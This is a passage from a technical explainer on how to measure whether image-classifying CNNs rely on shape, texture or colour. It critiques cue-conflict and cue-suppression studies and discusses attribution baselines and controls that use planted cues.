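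The measured shape bias also depends on which answers the network is allowed to give. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels, while the test concerns only a few categories. When Kim and colleagues counted a network's answer only if it was the top choice among all labels, CNNs named the shape in 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%. When they restricted the answers to the preselected classes, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Texture leads in both cases, but putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% in the first and 40% in the second.

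Anyone who runs a cue-conflict test should therefore report the shares of shape, texture and other answers, and list the labels available to the network.

### Training changes the preference

To test whether the preference for texture comes from the architecture, Geirhos and colleagues changed the training images. They redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting set, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer indicates the class, but the larger shapes mostly remain. Training on this set raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%.

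Classifying images in the new training set requires more than local patterns. Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested a BagNet limited to 9×9-pixel patches on the stylised version of ImageNet, and it reached only 10.0% top-five accuracy, compared with 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylised version.

The cue-conflict images are also products of style transfer, so this network may give more shape answers only because it was trained on similar images. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues used a different style-transfer algorithm for the training images. They also ran a control without any style transfer, in which they filled the silhouette of one object with a photograph of another object's texture. The network trained on stylised images still gave more shape answers than the ordinary one. Accuracy on ordinary photographs, counting only the network's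 top choice, fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both collections and then on ordinary photographs again brought it back to 76.7%.

Hermann and colleagues obtained a similar shift without using paintings. Standard training shows the network a random crop of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of its area and often cuts through the object's outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, and shape bias also rose in the three other designs they tested. They then returned to random crops and applied simple changes to half of the training images. The "neither" column in this table is 100% minus the two reported shares.

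| Training of ResNet-50 | Names shape | Names texture | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Edge filtering | 12.8% | 38.9% | 48.3% | 24.8% | 71.2% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| The same, with crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| The same, applied more often and for longer | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

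The Sobel filter, which keeps only an image's edges, shows the weakness of the ratio. It raised the shape bias by more than five points, but the network named the shape only 1.1 points more often. Most of the rise came from the network giving wrong answers where it had previously named the texture. In the last row, by contrast, the network named the shape more than three times as often as after standard training.

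Hermann and colleagues also trained new networks directly on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the label. One set consisted of large letters made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Convolutional networks can therefore learn shape easily, and their preference for texture depends largely on the training data and method. Shape bias can differ even between two ordinary AlexNets. Geirhos and colleagues measured 42.9% with a downloaded AlexNet, while Hermann and colleagues measured 28.2% with one they had trained on random crops.

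### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues object that style transfer carries over colour, contours and parts of silhouettes along with texture. A cat given elephant skin also takes on the elephant's colour, so the label "Indian elephant" may partly reflect the colour. Kim and colleagues found further signs of this mixing when they compared accuracies class by class. Networks' accuracy in naming the texture correlated with their accuracy on pure shape images, although the two should be unrelated if the texture contained no shape. Their accuracy in naming the shape mainly tracked their accuracy on edge drawings, not silhouettes, so the "shape" that survives style transfer may consist mostly of smaller contours.

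Burgert and colleagues also point out that the texture covers the whole picture, because style transfer filled the white backgrounds of the original objects. If the object takes up 40% of the picture, the other 60% contains evidence for the texture's class and none for the shape's. A ResNet averages its last feature maps over all positions, so this extra area could easily determine the answer. Ordinary CNNs showed a weaker preference for texture on the filled silhouettes, which kept their white backgrounds, and this gives the objection some support. But the silhouettes also have a sharp outline against white, and Geirhos and colleagues consider them harder to interpret because they don't separate texture and shape as clearly.

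Their remaining objection is that the response screen showed a silhouette-like icon for each category, which may have led undecided participants to match shapes. This could have inflated the human score, but it can't have affected the networks.

Even perfect conflict images would measure only a network's preference (which cue it follows when the two disagree), not its reliance on either cue. Suppose a class gets 6 points of its logit from texture and 4 from shape, and the strongest rival class has a logit of 3. The correct class still wins by 4 to 3 without the texture and by 6 to 3 without the shape, so the network doesn't rely on either cue alone. But if the texture and shape belong to different classes, the network picks the texture's class by 6 to 4 every time, and its shape bias is 0%.

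### Removing one cue from photographs

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. They altered each photograph in four ways:

- To remove global shape, they cut it into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide.
- To remove local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid, which gives pieces about 37 pixels wide.
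- To remove texture, they applied a bilateral filter. This replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings in which near pixels of similar colour count most, so it smooths fur or gravel but leaves strong edges fairly sharp.
- To remove colour, they converted it to greyscale.

Each person saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons. People could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

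| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
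| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training, which is close to the networks of 2019, lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. A modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy the same architecture retained in the 6×6 test. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional design, retained slightly more. CLIP, which learned from captioned images, came closest to people. EfficientNet also had elaborate training but was as sensitive to the loss of local shape as the basic ResNet-50.

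Removing colour reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. The basic ResNet-50 lost 7.6% of its accuracy, and people lost almost none. Burgert and colleagues also removed two cues at once from five collections of everyday photographs. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and lost nearly all their accuracy when only colour remained. The colour-only result agrees with the low scores of ImageNet networks on pixel-averaged images.

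The rankings were different for medical and satellite images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five collections of each. Converting images to greyscale substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections, as expected for stained tissue or skin lesions. It did not affect chest X-rays, which have no colour. The result for eye scans is weak evidence because that network labelled only 57.5% of the unaltered images correctly. Smoothing moderately reduced accuracy on tissue slides and blood cells. On all five satellite collections, smoothing caused a large loss and removing colour had a clear effect. Shuffling did less harm there than on everyday photographs, since fields and housing estates look much the same when their parts are rearranged.

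Pretraining on ImageNet made the satellite networks up to 20% less sensitive to losing texture or colour. A ResNet-50 can rely on different cues depending on its training data, so a result from ImageNet doesn't carry over to a skin-lesion classifier.

### Does shuffling measure reliance on shape?

Measurements by Burgert and colleagues show that the filter removes a smaller share of texture than the shuffling removes of local shape, although the comparison between the two assumes that these shares are similar. With nearly the same settings as in the main test, the filter left 55% of the local variation in brightness and 49% of the fine detail. After 6×6 shuffling, two measures of edge structure fell to 21% and 15%. The test therefore compares removing about half the texture with removing about four fifths of the shape.

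Shuffling also creates straight seams. Burgert and colleagues report that it left both texture measures at exactly 100%, but their formulas cap these measures at that value, so they would not show any texture that the seams added. A separate control is more informative. Burgert and colleagues took the lines along the seams of a shuffled photograph, two pixels wide, and drew them over the unshuffled original. These are the shares of accuracy that remained:

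| Network | 4×4, lines only | 4×4, shuffled | 8×8, lines only | 8×8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80.9% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87.0% | 83.7% | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95.7% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the lines alone don't explain the effect of shuffling, since shuffling always did more harm. But the 8×8 lines had a large effect on both ResNet-50s, even though they cover only about 12% of the picture. The basic one lost 46 points, almost half of the 93 it lost to shuffling, and the modern one lost 45, compared with 66 from shuffling. These shares are rough, because the lines also interrupt some contours and losses of this kind need not add up. The conclusion is most secure for ConvNeXtV2, which the lines hardly affected.

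In the earlier example with logits, the correct class kept 6 points after its shape was removed, and its rival had 3. If the seams in a shuffled photograph resembled a fence and "fence" were the rival, they might add 5 points to it, putting it ahead by 8 to 6. The network would then appear to rely on shape, although it follows texture in every conflict. A shuffled photograph lacks a cue and is also an unfamiliar kind of image, which is the same problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to give up silhouettes.

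The improvement from modern training might have a similar cause. Modern training pastes rectangular pieces of one photograph into another, so seams are common in the training images, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities could affect their results. However, the control with the lines weakens this explanation. Modern training left accuracy almost unchanged with 8×8 lines (55.4% against 54.0%), but raised it from 6.9% to 34.4% with real shuffling.

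The choice of photographs also matters. Burgert and colleagues mostly selected those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. Such photographs contain more evidence than the network needs, so a mild alteration may leave the label unchanged. When they repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy without texture, compared with 79.5% in the main test. Without local shape it kept 24%, close to the earlier 27.6%. Part of the extra loss without texture may come from the finer labels, because a network may need the texture of fur to tell dog breeds apart. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Corn, zebra and stone wall were among the classes least affected by shuffling.

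The scoring rule also makes networks look less like people than they are. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer only if its category had a probability above 0.5. When they used the most probable category instead, the share that ConvNeXtV2 kept without local shape rose from 65% to 75%, about the same as for people. The share for the basic ResNet-50 rose only from 28% to 36%, so its weakness doesn't depend on this rule.

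The hardest problem is deciding what "local shape" means. Shuffling the pieces of a 6×6 grid destroys any pattern that extends over more than about 37 pixels, whether it is the contour of an ear or the wrinkles of elephant skin. After this shuffling, only about 2% of the possible 33×33-pixel patches avoid a seam between pieces, compared with about 43% after 3×3 shuffling. A BagNet that uses patches of this size would therefore probably lose much of its accuracy in the "local shape" test and little in the "global shape" test, as the basic ResNet-50 did, even though many would call it a texture classifier. No one seems to have run these tests on BagNets, though they are freely available.

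### Two replies from 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, address the problem that the alterations differ in strength. They replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which bends the picture smoothly and leaves no seams. To remove texture, they used Gaussian blur, a local average that also softens edges. They compared the two at settings that reduced the differences between classes by the same amount.

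Their measure of damage doesn't use any of the tested networks. It describes every picture by a fixed set of numbers about its details at several scales and places, and then finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered photographs. In this space, $S_B$ is the spread between the category averages and $S_W$ the spread within the categories. The index is

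$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}, \qquad J = \frac{S_B}{S_W}$$

If the ratio $J$ is 2.0 for the originals and 1.2 after blurring, the index is 0.4, so the blur removed 40% of the separation. At equal values of the index, all five CNNs, including a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

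The matching is an improvement, but it probably didn't reverse the result. Jiang and colleagues also report accuracies without matching, using one typical setting of each alteration. ResNet-50 kept only 64% under blur and 72% under distortion, and three of the other four CNNs also did worse under blur. Unless the two settings were equally damaging, most of the reversal came from choosing different alterations. The blur also reduced one of their edge measures to 57%, so part of its effect may be a loss of shape.

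The index may be biased towards their conclusion. It depends on where each detail lies, so bending an ear a few pixels to the side counts as damage even if the ear remains easy to recognise. Convolutional networks tolerate small shifts fairly well, so a distortion might remove less of what a network uses than a blur with the same index. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the space, using up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 photographs on which they measured the original separation. With so many dimensions and so few photographs, $J_{\text{original}}$ is almost certainly too high, and any alteration that moves a picture from its fitted position lowers the ratio. They found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, and limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, photographs and features that they used.

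Kim and colleagues took another route and gave up combining the cues in one picture. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as "hourglass", and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as "strawberry". For the former they drew the object's contours in white on black. For the latter they cut small patches from inside the object and rearranged them. They used 300 source photographs per class and scored each network by the rank $r_i$ of the correct label in its full list of answers:

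$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Ranks of 1, 2 and 10 on three images give a sensitivity of about 0.53. The preference for texture is the sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of the sensitivities to texture and shape. For a standard ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. Kim and colleagues take this to agree with Burgert and colleagues' view that the network doesn't rely strongly on texture.

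That conclusion goes further than the test allows. Like other texture images, these drawings and patches show only whether a cue is sufficient. The two cues never compete, and they belong to different classes. Kim and colleagues selected classes whose cues people and networks could recognise clearly, so a value near one half may reflect this selection as much as the network. White line drawings on black are also as far from ordinary photographs as the edge drawings that Geirhos and colleagues abandoned, although the CNNs still ranked the correct label first for 46% of them on average.

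Measuring sensitivity to shape and texture separately is more useful than taking their ratio. On the conflict images, 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s showed a large shift towards shape. On the new images, adversarial training didn't significantly change the preference or raise sensitivity to either cue. The apparent gain in shape recognition may therefore have come from the networks giving fewer texture answers, as with edge filtering.

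Kim and colleagues also turned the suppression results into a preference score and applied it to networks whose training was meant to strengthen shape. The score didn't shift towards shape even for those trained on images with conflicting cues, which Kim and colleagues count against the suppression test. But that group included only three networks, and the criticism assumes that the training had its intended effect, which a measure of reliance ought to test independently.

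### What the data on both sides support

The suppression results are largely consistent with what Geirhos and colleagues found when they set texture against global shape. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the parts of the object changed places, and lost most of it only when the pieces became small. Both sets of results indicate that a ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training depends heavily on patterns a few dozen pixels wide and much less on the overall outline. Geirhos and colleagues would count many of these patterns as texture, while Burgert and colleagues count the contours among them as local shape.

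In conflict images, style transfer puts one object's texture on another object's shape. CNNs with standard training classify these images by texture more often than by shape, as Geirhos, Hermann and Kim and their colleagues all found using different networks and scoring rules. This finding is narrower than its common summary, that CNNs are texture-biased. The preference isn't a fixed property of convolution, since changing the training images reversed it in the same architecture. It also doesn't show that the network would fail without the texture.

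The suppression tests suggest that ResNet-50 can recognise most clear photographs after moderate smoothing of their fine texture. They don't settle whether it relies more on texture or on local shape. The answer changed when Jiang and colleagues replaced the filter and the shuffling with blur and distortion, and no pair of alterations so far removes texture and local shape separately. Colour can be removed with almost no effect on either, by converting the image to greyscale. The results for colour also agree. Burgert and colleagues found that the basic ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy in greyscale, and Jiang and colleagues found that theirs kept 88%.

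A tester can avoid much of the dispute by describing each alteration in pixels. "Accuracy fell to 28% when pieces 37 pixels wide changed places" is true under either definition of texture. Testing a series of piece sizes, each with a control for the seams, would show the scale of the features a network relies on.

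## Misleading results and the controls that expose them

A test with plain colours or textures can make a network seem to depend on a cue that it hardly uses, or it can miss a cue that the network relies on. These errors need different controls, so it helps to know which one is more likely in a given result.

### A forced choice

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a plain blue image a logit of 1.2 for "ship", 0.9 for "horse" and 0.3 for "frog". Softmax converts these to a 47% probability for "ship", which becomes the label. On a plain grey image, the logit for "ship" is 1.1 and the other two are unchanged, so "ship" still gets 44%. A network with no preference would give each class 33%. Of the blue image's excess over 33%, about 11 points come from a general preference for "ship" and fewer than 3 from the blue. Without the grey control, a tester might report that the network associates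 blue with ships.

The network has to choose a class even for a single-colour image, which exaggerates the role of the colour. Comparing logits across colours corrects for this, but one grey image isn't enough for the comparison. If the logit for "ship" varies by 0.3 among ten greys and browns unrelated to ships, a rise of 0.1 on blue means little. The label can also hide a response to colour, because a logit can change without changing which class scores highest. A near-chance score on pixel-averaged images therefore doesn't show that a network ignores colour.

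Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, offer a partial explanation of default classes. They studied how a network's output changes as its input becomes less like the training data, and found that it often moves towards the same answer for every image. This answer is close to the best one a network could give without seeing the image at all. For a classifier with the usual training loss, that is the list of class frequencies in the training set:

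$$p^*_c = \frac{N_c}{N}$$

A network with no usable evidence should give class $c$ a probability of about $N_c/N$, where $N_c$ is the number of training images of class $c$ and $N$ is the total number of training images. If half of the training photographs show ships, for example, it should give "ship" a probability of about 50%.

Kang and colleagues found that adding noise to the test images weakened the signal in the later layers of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The features of noisy images matched the next layer's weights less well, so less of the signal got through, and the biases, which don't depend on the image, increasingly determined the output. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the class frequencies. The signal also weakened in an ImageNet ResNet-50 when they gave it sketches and artistic renditions of objects.

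Their test sets contained no single-colour images, which may behave differently. Batch normalisation can turn missing edges into a strong positive signal, so a plain field doesn't have to produce weak features. A tester can check by measuring how far the output probabilities $p_c$ are from the class frequencies:

$$D = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{p^*_c}$$

If the three classes are equally common, $D$ is 0.06 for the blue image above, whereas a completely certain answer would give 1.10. The network has almost no preference among the classes, so the label "ship" is almost no evidence that it associates blue with ships. If the classes are not equally common, the tester should first check whether the default class is the most frequent one.

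A large distance from the constant answer shows that something in the image still affects the output, though it may not be the cue under test. Kang and colleagues describe a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. As they added more impulse noise, which gives scattered pixels extreme values, the estimates rose and moved away from the constant answer. They suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Adversarial changes to handwritten digits also moved a classifier's output away from the constant answer and strengthened its features.

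A network can also learn to decline to answer. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ on average, so a network without evidence should decline. As CIFAR-10 photographs became noisier, the reward-trained network declined more often, while a standard classifier with the same option almost never did. If a reward-trained network still labelled plain blue "ship", that label would be better evidence of reliance on colour than the same label from a standard classifier. But the newly trained network may use different cues from the one the tester wanted to study.

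### Cues that work together or replace each other

A negative result can be wrong too, as with the imaginary classifier that needs both blue and a hull. A single hidden unit can produce this rule. Suppose it receives 1 for blue and 1 for the outline of a hull, and has a bias of −1.5:

$$u = \max(0,\; b + h - 1.5)$$

Here $b$ is 1 if blue is present and 0 if it is absent, and $h$ does the same for the hull. On plain blue the sum is −0.5, so the unit returns zero, as it does on plain grey. With both blue and a hull, it returns 0.5.

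The margin for "ship" is its logit minus that of the strongest rival, and the network labels the image "ship" when the margin is positive. In the first network below, the margin is $12u - 2$. In the second, either cue is enough and having both adds nothing. In the third, each cue adds 3 points to the margin.

| Image | Needs both | Either is enough | Adds them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | −2 | −2 | −2 |
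| Plain blue | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hull on grey | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hull on blue | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Gain from turning plain grey blue** | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| **Loss from turning the blue behind the hull grey** | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The plain-colour test measures the gain, while the loss shows how much the network needs blue when the hull is visible. The two measures rank the networks in opposite orders. The test finds no effect of blue in the network that can't recognise a ship without it, so the tester misses a necessary cue. It finds the largest effect in the network that never needs blue, where the tester may mistake a sufficient cue for a necessary one.

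The same control exposes both errors. The tester runs all four images and computes

$$I = m_{\text{both}} - m_{\text{blue}} - m_{\text{hull}} + m_{\text{neither}}$$

where $m$ is the margin. This interaction equals the loss minus the gain, so it is 6 for the first network, −6 for the second and 0 for the third. Only when it is close to zero does a plain colour indicate how much the margin would fall if the colour disappeared from the full picture. The tester needs margins for this calculation, because the second and third networks give every image in the table the same label.

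Whether blue is necessary also depends on what else is in the picture. The third network still labels a hull on a grey background "ship", with a margin of 1, so blue is not necessary there. If fog hid part of the hull and removed 2 points of evidence, the margin would be 2 on blue water and −1 on grey, and blue would be necessary. A tester should therefore repeat the comparison with many hulls, including some that are hard to recognise.

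Four easily made images can show whether a network relies on the colour of elephant skin, its texture or both: the skin in its natural grey, the same skin tinted green, a plain grey field and a plain green field. If only the grey skin produces a high logit for "Indian elephant", the network needs the colour and the wrinkles together. Testing just the plain grey field or just the green skin would not have revealed this.

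### The blank image as a baseline

Single-colour images also have a role in attribution methods, which divide a network's score for a photograph among its pixels. Many of these methods compare the photograph with a baseline, often a plain black image, that is supposed to contain no evidence. If the network treats black as evidence for a class, the heatmap will be misleading.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced one widely used method, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It gives pixel value $i$ the credit

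$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ the baseline and $f$ the logit for the class. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the baseline gradually turns into the photograph. The integral averages how strongly the logit responds to pixel value $i$ along the way, and the first factor multiplies this by the total change in that value. The credits of all pixels add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

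If a pixel has the same value in the photograph and the baseline, the first factor is zero, and the pixel gets no credit however much the network depends on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera. With a black baseline, the camera's black pixels get no credit, although they very likely help the network recognise it.

A black baseline can hide the most important part of a medical image. The darker a lesion is, the closer it is to the baseline and the less credit its pixels receive. For *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish melanoma from two benign kinds of skin lesion. They rejected a black baseline because black is strongly associated with melanoma.

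A network with two inputs makes the problem concrete. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of the lesion and $x_2$ that of the surrounding skin, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the melanoma score be $3(1-x_1) + 3(1-x_2)$. A photograph with a dark lesion (0.1) on lighter skin (0.7) scores 3.6. The credits depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Its own score | Credit for lesion | Credit for skin |
|---|---|---|---|
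| Black | 6 | −0.3 | −2.1 |
| Mid-grey | 3 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| White | 0 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The black baseline makes the lesion look almost irrelevant. The black image also has a melanoma score of 6, higher than any other image can reach, so every photograph appears to contain evidence against melanoma. With a white baseline, the lesion provides most of the evidence for melanoma. All three rows are correct, but each shows how the photograph differs from its own baseline image.

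Running the baseline through the network as a single-colour image would have revealed the problem. Sundararajan and his co-authors consider a black image a natural way to represent the absence of objects, but they advise users to check that the baseline scores near zero. They add that a low score alone isn't enough, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change can score zero for "elephant" and still show a microscope.

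Noise is a common alternative, and Margeloiu and colleagues used both uniform noise and the original photograph with random noise added. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) objects that black and uniform noise are both unlike anything in the training set, so neither is a meaningful reference. Another option is to use many ordinary images as baselines and average the credits. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) tried this on Inception v4, an ImageNet network. With a black baseline, integrated gradients failed to highlight black pixels, while averaging over dataset images no longer forced any one colour to be unimportant.

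Training can also make a network treat its baseline as neutral. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) describes a network that classified molecules and was trained on batches of 99 examples, including 33 empty molecules labelled 1 and another 33 labelled 0. The network learned to give the empty molecule a score of 0.5. An image classifier could learn to treat plain colours as neutral in the same way, but this training would then be the reason it didn't respond to them, and a single-colour test would no longer show anything about its use of colour in photographs.

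Recent guidelines differ on what makes a baseline neutral. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that a baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the network gives the competing classes equal scores. Their algorithm searches for points on this boundary and picks one for each input. They tested it only on synthetic data.

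However, a baseline can still contain features when the network is undecided between classes. Suppose the two-input network diagnoses melanoma when the score exceeds 3. A plain mid-grey image and an image of a black lesion on white skin both lie exactly on the decision boundary. The dark lesion in the photograph gets a credit of 1.2 against the first baseline and −0.3 against the second. The result therefore depends heavily on the rule for choosing a boundary point, and any pixel that matches the chosen baseline still gets no credit.

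Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, accept that the result depends on the baseline and ask researchers to report which one they used. They consider a baseline of zeros almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred copy of the photograph or the mean image, which for ImageNet is a uniform grey. Zeros represent black in raw pixel values but the mean colour after the usual normalisation, so a tester should report the actual colour.

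Their survey also shows how the baseline affects the division of credit between cues that only work together. If the score is $f = x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ stands for blue and $x_2$ for a hull, then at the point (1, 1) a baseline of (0, 0) gives each cue a credit of ½. A baseline of (1, 0), which already contains the blue, gives all the credit to the hull. A heatmap made with a blue baseline would therefore give the colour no credit, even though the score would be zero without it.

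### Networks with known cues

Nobody knows which cues most trained networks rely on, so a tester can't tell whether a surprising result is right. One remedy is to try the test on networks trained on images in which the tester planted a cue.

*How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* (Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy, 2023) introduces a task in which brightness determines the class. Each image shows a uniform grey disc on black, partly covered by small squares of random brightness. On a scale from 0 to 255, discs in the first class have a brightness of 0–30, 120–150 or 210–240. The other two classes have similarly scattered ranges, so the network can't classify discs just by separating dark from light.

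Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy trained a small CNN on intact images and, as their appendix explains, trained another on images whose pixels had been shuffled. The first reached an accuracy of 91.7% and the second 84.5%, against a base rate of 35.3%. They conclude from the drop that the network relied on shape as well as brightness. But the second network had learned to work without discs, so the difference of 7.2 points shows how much harder the task was for a small network without shape, not how much the first network relied on it. For a larger CNN, the accuracies were 98.2% and 97.6%, so removing shape made little difference when the network had enough capacity.

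The smallest disc covers about 800 pixels and the largest square only 81, so the most common brightness other than black usually belongs to the disc, even after shuffling. Brightness alone is therefore almost enough for the task, but a network trained on ordinary images may still need the disc's outline to find the relevant brightness.

The task would be a good way to validate the single-colour test, because the rule assigns most plain greys to a class. A tester could give the trained network a plain field at each brightness level and count the correct answers. If the network classified 98% of the discs correctly but few of the plain fields, the test would have missed a cue that is known to determine the class. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy used discs instead of plain fields to study hidden units, and found feature maps that responded to particular ranges of brightness.

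Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, planted cues in CIFAR-10 photographs, which they enlarged to 224×224 pixels. In one version, about 5% of the pixels were black or white, in a fixed pattern for each class. In another, they added a faint noise pattern that also depended on the class. In the most extreme version, a single pixel out of 50,176 had a position and colour that identified the class. They then trained a VGG-16 and a ResNet-101, both already trained on ImageNet, on these images and tested them in three ways:

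| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Planted cue of the correct class | nearly 100% |
| Planted cue of another class | 0% |
| No planted cue | about chance |

In the last two rows, an accuracy of zero, well below chance, means that the planted cue overrode everything else in the photograph, while chance accuracy without the cue means that the networks could no longer use shape to identify the objects. The cue was therefore necessary for these networks. To validate a probe input as well, a tester could place each pattern on a plain grey field and check whether the network predicts the corresponding class.

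In their second experiment, Malhotra and Bowers added a pixel that revealed the class to the photographs of three classes and left the other seven classes unchanged. A VGG-16 trained on these images reached nearly 90% accuracy on the unchanged classes. For the three altered classes it relied entirely on the pixel, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to below chance when the pixel was missing. A good test of this network should detect reliance on the pixel for those three classes only.

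In a third experiment, a VGG-16 trained first on the original CIFAR-10 photographs and then on altered ones came to rely on the pixel and performed close to chance without it. A tester can therefore make an already trained network rely on an added cue.

To check the single-colour test, the tester could add a slight blue tint to all photographs of one class, train the network, and see whether a plain blue image raises the logit of that class. Because a tint on every photograph is an unusually reliable cue, a test that detects it may still miss weaker cues. The tester should therefore also train networks with the tint on, say, 80% or 60% of the class's photographs and on some photographs of other classes.

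Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure from text classification in which researchers plant a telltale word, confirm that the trained network depends on it, and only then check whether an attribution method finds it. For images, a tester could confirm this dependence by removing the planted tint from the test photographs and measuring the drop in accuracy.

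### Untrained and label-shuffled networks

An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, is a useful baseline for plain colours, textures and heatmaps. A second control is a network trained as usual on the same photographs, but with their labels randomly shuffled.

Sarpong and Commey recommend both for checking attribution methods, following earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues. Guided backpropagation, one such method, produced similar heatmaps for trained image classifiers and for copies with random weights, so its maps reveal little about what a network has learned. For the brightness task, Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy used a modified form of guided backpropagation to show that the inside of the disc was important, but they report no test of their version on an untrained network. The task guarantees that brightness is the relevant cue, but the heatmaps alone are weaker evidence.

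For plain colours, a network trained on shuffled labels is a stricter control than an untrained one. Unlike an untrained network, it has biases that reflect the class frequencies and filters shaped by real photographs, but its training gave it no general link between colour and class. It therefore shows how large a colour response can arise without such a link. Shuffling the labels of the test images after the run, as in the null for pixel-averaged images, takes much less computation, but it only tests whether the answers match the classes more often than chance.

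The test needs more than one label-shuffled network, because a single one may memorise individual photographs and so connect blue with "ship" by accident. If the real network and $n$ shuffled networks were all equally likely to give the highest response, the real network would do so with probability $1/(n+1)$, so reaching 5% takes 19 shuffled networks. Training that many is feasible with CIFAR-10 but takes far more compute with ImageNet. The scale of the logits may also differ between networks, so the tester should divide each network's adjusted logits by their standard deviation across colours and classes before comparing networks.

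These controls can reject a result but cannot confirm it. Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both checks and still be uninformative. The controls also do not distinguish a sufficient cue from a necessary one.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

A tester can measure how often a test is right by running it on networks with planted cues. The detection rate is how often the test reports a dependence on the cue when there is one, and the false-alarm rate is how often it reports one when there is none. Carletti and colleagues published tests on plain colours, and Geirhos and colleagues published tests on textures, but neither group reported either rate.

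Suppose a tester trains 20 networks on data where one class has a blue tint and 20 on data where the tint is equally common in all classes. The single-colour test flags 17 of the first group and 3 of the second. The detection rate is 85% (95% confidence interval 62% to 97%), and the false-alarm rate is 15% (3% to 38%). The intervals are wide with only 20 networks per group, so the tester should report the counts along with the percentages. Even zero false alarms in 20 networks would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 14%.

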